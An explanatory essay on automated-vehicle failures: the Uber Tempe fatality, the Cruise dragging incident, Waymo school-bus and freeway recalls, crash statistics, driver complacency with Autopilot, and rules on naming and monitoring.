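On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, obtained the car's data and published a timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

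Uber's software predicted where things would go in four steps:

1. It classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. It gave the object a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. An object classified as "other" got no goal, and the software assumed that it would stay where it was.
3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path.
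4. If the classification changed, it ignored the earlier positions and started again.

The table shows what this produced in Tempe.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
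| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the woman until the impact, but the software failed to predict that she would keep walking across the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the evidence of her earlier movement, and whenever a classification lasted, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as cars and bicycles usually do. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did, it might still have predicted her path from her speed.

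The assumption that things in a lane move along the lane is an example of a shortcut. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Nearly all of those trips would have gone just as well whether the software predicted people's paths from their movements or from the road markings, so the trips provided little evidence of what it would do when someone crossed in the middle of a block.

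A correct prediction as late as 2.6 seconds before impact would probably have let the car stop in time. At that point, the car first classified the woman as a bicycle and was nearly 50 metres away from her. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits, which capped its braking at 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up.

The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause in which the car would check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Nothing alerted the operator when the pause began. If a collision was still unavoidable after the pause, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard if braking would only make a collision less severe.

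A human driver would usually have braked as hard as possible. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in roughly 21 metres. It was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. Brakes take a moment to build up pressure, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly than the recorded 39 mph. This part of the failure concerns how the software used information to control the car. People at Uber had decided how the car should respond to unavoidable collisions, so its response does not show that it did not care about her life. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid the collision.

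The Volvo also had a simpler factory-fitted system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically. Uber's software switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the system's manufacturer, so these results are probably optimistic. They still suggest that Uber's more sophisticated system was more dangerous here than Volvo's simpler one.

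### A collision classified as the wrong kind

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent concluded that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact. It also found that the taxi could not have predicted that the other car would hit her (Carrier Management, 2024). The worse error came afterwards, when the software classified the collision as a side impact. After a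 side impact, the taxi was supposed to pull over.

The taxi dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it when it pulled over, a manoeuvre that makes sense after a scrape with another car because it clears the lane. Most of her body was out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. But her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera until the taxi's final stop, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, where there was little reason to pull over.

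A human driver who saw a woman fall in front of the car and then felt a bump would probably suspect that she was underneath, even if she was out of sight. The taxi had tracked her until just before the impact, so it had the information a person would use to reach this conclusion, but it did not combine it. Experiments on infants' reactions to hidden objects and the IntPhys 2 videos test something similar, but in this crash, losing track of a hidden object had consequences for a person.

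The Cruise evidence is weaker than the evidence from Tempe. The NTSB is independent and could check Uber's data on the car's movements against Volvo's recording units. Exponent worked for Cruise, and Koopman (2024), who used Exponent's report to analyse the accident, notes that the published version is redacted. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the companion report on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. But the technical findings are embarrassing enough for Cruise that there is little reason to suspect Exponent of inventing them.

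Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents described by Fortune (2024). On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise's summary, one of the DMV's reasons was that the company had not disclosed that the car had dragged her when they met the morning after the crash. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. An outsider who heard only the first account would have concluded that the taxi did the right thing after hitting her, much as a selectively edited video of a robot can hide what went wrong.

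### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Drivers in the United States must stop and wait while a stopped school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them while the signals were still active.

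Waymo described the cause in a mandatory filing that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known trouble with school buses until Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received the new software in mid-September. With it, the system could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and Waymo wrote that the system then "reasoned that it should proceed".

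The cars had correctly recognised a situation in which they should stop, but a wrong prediction about the bus then activated a rule that took priority over stopping. A person would see that the bus was not about to move, and would in any case consider a child's safety more important than a delay. Waymo changed the software so that avoiding a delay no longer takes priority over staying stopped. A robot's record is evidence only about the software that produced it, so millions of miles with the old version could not reveal a fault that came with the new one.

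Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations for illegally passing school buses and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company would comply. Waymo declined because it believed the software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

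The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

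An onlooker would have seen the same behaviour as in the autumn and might have blamed the same fault. But this time the car's cautious response was right, and the car acted instead on the person's mistaken judgment. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished updating its cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The NTSB is conducting a separate investigation to establish the probable cause of the Austin incidents.

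Waymo had two other recalls in 2026, which involved different kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. These cars had the relevant information but did not reduce their speed enough. In the other recall, cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, the planned remedy was to make the software both detect and avoid such zones, so recognition seems to have been part of the problem.

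Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and resumed it later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

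### Safer on average

An investigation can establish how one failure happened but not how common such failures are, since nobody investigates the trips on which nothing goes wrong. Crash counts are not much help either. Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), but Waymo also runs by far the largest driverless taxi service, so one would expect it to have most of the crashes. In Los Angeles, accidents involving its cars tripled in a year as it added vehicles, yet the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that its crash rate per million miles is falling.

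To compare Waymo with human drivers, researchers divide crashes by distance for both:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes / Waymo miles) ÷ (human crashes / human miles)

In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with no one in the driver's seat. They estimated that the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The pedestrian figure agrees with Waymo's claim of "twelve times fewer" such crashes, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), because a 92% reduction leaves about one twelfth as many. Waymo more recently claimed reductions of 82% in crashes with injuries and 95% in serious crashes, according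 to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed paper, and they had to estimate the rate for human drivers from police records, which miss many minor crashes. Errors in that estimate could change the percentages, but only an enormous error could turn a 92% reduction into an increase. It is reasonable to believe that, on the kinds of road where Waymo drove, its cars were much safer than the average human driver in terms of injuries.

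Deaths are too rare for the same conclusion. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone before we could be confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers, who at the time caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as they are, its chance of driving n million miles without a death would be

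e^(−0.0109 n)

An ordinary fleet would more likely than not have driven 56.7 million miles without a death too, since its chance of doing so is 54%. That chance falls below 5% only after 275 million miles.

Cars with a low crash rate can still fail in strange ways. None of the school-bus violations in the 2025 recall involved a collision, so they don't appear in the crash statistics. An average over all trips also doesn't show how the cars behave around school buses, which are a tiny part of all driving. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a human driver can sensibly go by the average. Austin's school district had good reason to go by the incidents instead, because it was concerned only with the hours when children were getting on and off buses. To settle the matter, it would need the violation rate per encounter with a stopped school bus, for both Waymo and human drivers.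 Waymo considered human violation rates when it decided on the recall, but its recall report doesn't give them.

Human drivers' errors are also more independent. If one person misunderstands a road closure, the next driver may well understand it. Waymo's cars share their software, which helps explain how three of them could enter the same closure. If a hundred of these cars stop correctly for the same bus, that counts as closer to one success than to a hundred, as with repeated trials on one rough shelf.

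Comparison with a human driver can matter even for a single crash. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child reported minor injuries, and the NTSB began an investigation. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that according to its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car's quick braking made the injuries less severe. But the comparison depends on which driver the model assumes, since a cautious person might have driven past the school at less than 17 mph.

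### Drivers who stop watching

The employee in Uber's car was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

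The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that nearly always works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. We don't know what she believed about the car. She might have thought it could predict what pedestrians would do, or only that nothing ever happened on this route, and either belief would have made her phone more tempting. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A more reliable automatic system leaves its human supervisor less to do, and people are bad at watching for hours for something that hardly ever happens.

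Tesla's Autopilot gives the same job to ordinary drivers. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had examined 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of these for at least ten. Most of the drivers whose data NHTSA could analyse braked or steered too late or not at all. NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part.

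NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It blamed the combination of weak checks on drivers' attention and a system they could use almost anywhere, and criticised the name for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls. NHTSA immediately opened a second inquiry into whether that recall was adequate, because crashes had continued.

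These findings are good evidence that many drivers weren't paying attention, but more indirect evidence of what they expected the car to do. A driver who looks away for ten seconds may trust the car, or may be tired or reading a message, as drivers sometimes were before Autopilot existed. The investigation also covered only crashes, so it doesn't show how many drivers supervise the system properly or whether drivers crash more often with it than without it. To find out what drivers assume, researchers have to ask them or test them.

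### Names and smooth driving

In a survey published in 2020, Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, gave about 2,000 drivers the names of five driver assistance systems without saying who made them. All five systems required constant supervision. When asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. At most 33% thought so for any of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". Most of the drivers had never used these systems, so the difference shows what people infer from a name when they know little else. It may also reflect what they had heard about Teslas in the news.

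Owners can judge a system by more than its name. In 2022 the same institute published a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. In it, 53% of people using General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of those using Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those using Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. If the name were the main influence, we would expect Autopilot to have the highest share. Super Cruise lets people take their hands off the wheel on certain roads while a camera checks where they are looking, which may have led its users to conclude that it needs less supervision. The groups also differed in age and other respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

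*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports an experiment that the research company Westat ran for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. The researchers introduced the same system to some people as "AutonoDrive", in a briefing that stressed what it could do, and to others as "DriveAssist", in a briefing that stressed its limits. The first group overestimated the system much more often. We can't tell how much the name and the briefing each contributed because the researchers changed them together, though an ambitious name and an enthusiastic description usually come together in a showroom too.

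Drivers who supervise an automated car can still fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had people ride for about half an hour on a test track in a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. The researchers had told them that the system had limits and that they were responsible for the car, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane, and the automated car did not brake. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the obstacle, although they were looking at it.

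Many of the drivers who crashed had apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Half an hour of smooth steering is evidence that a car can follow a lane, but these drivers took it to mean that the car could also handle obstacles, which they had never seen it do. They inferred one skill from another and had only a few seconds to notice the mistake. This also makes inattention a less complete explanation of the Tesla crashes, since some drivers may have seen the hazard in time and waited for the car to brake.

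Like the people who followed the guide robot in the staged fire, these drivers could rely on the machine without thinking it understood anything. They misjudged which situations the car could handle.

### The Benavides verdict

A court had to consider a driver's expectations after a crash in the Florida Keys on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on and bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

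McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in its way. Tesla argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. Both accounts can be true, because a driver can wrongly expect his car to brake while he is pressing the pedal that keeps it from braking, especially if he does not know what the pedal overrides.

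In a November 2026 filing, Tesla asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict. It blames the driver's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side argues that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that the driver "was misled about the safety" of Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the verdict stands, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, from $200 million to about $129 million.

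Business groups and plaintiffs' lawyers, who both have an obvious interest in the outcome, disagree about how verdicts like the $243 million one against Tesla affect innovation. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce warn that such verdicts could discourage useful products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

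The verdict is limited evidence of what Tesla drivers in general believe, because the jury only had to divide responsibility for one crash. McGee was also describing his expectations years later, when it was in his interest to share the blame. But his account fits the test-track experiment, in which people with much less reason to excuse themselves made a similar mistake.

### Rules on names and monitoring

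Regulators have tried to reduce such mistakes by controlling what companies call their systems and by making cars check whether the driver is attentive.

Since 2023, California has prohibited manufacturers and dealers from naming or advertising a driver assistance feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already brought a case against Tesla under older advertising rules. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading, and gave the company time to change its marketing to avoid having its licence to sell cars suspended. Tesla stopped using the word in its Californian marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licence. In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government reserve certain terms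 for vehicles authorised to drive themselves, and makes it an offence to market other vehicles in a way likely to confuse people about whether those vehicles need supervision.

Teoh's survey gives some support to such naming rules, since names affect what people expect of a system when they have no other information. The rules will have less effect on owners who have watched their car drive well for months. A company can also call its system an assistant but still publish videos in which nobody touches the wheel.

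Older driver monitoring systems, including those in early versions of Autopilot, only measured whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel, which a driver can do while looking at a phone. Cameras can track the driver's head and eyes. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems, came into force in September 2024. It requires cars to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and it bars manufacturers from describing a system in ways that mislead customers about its abilities. The United States, which does not apply UN vehicle regulations, has relied more on recalls.

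A camera might well have detected that Uber's operator was looking down, for nearly seven seconds at a time. It would have helped less with Victor's 21 drivers, who were already looking at the obstacle. They needed to know in advance that the car might not brake for it. A carmaker could teach this by letting new owners experience the failure safely, for example in a car that doesn't brake for a foam obstacle on a test track. Researchers could then check whether these owners brake sooner the next time, including for obstacles that look nothing like the foam one.
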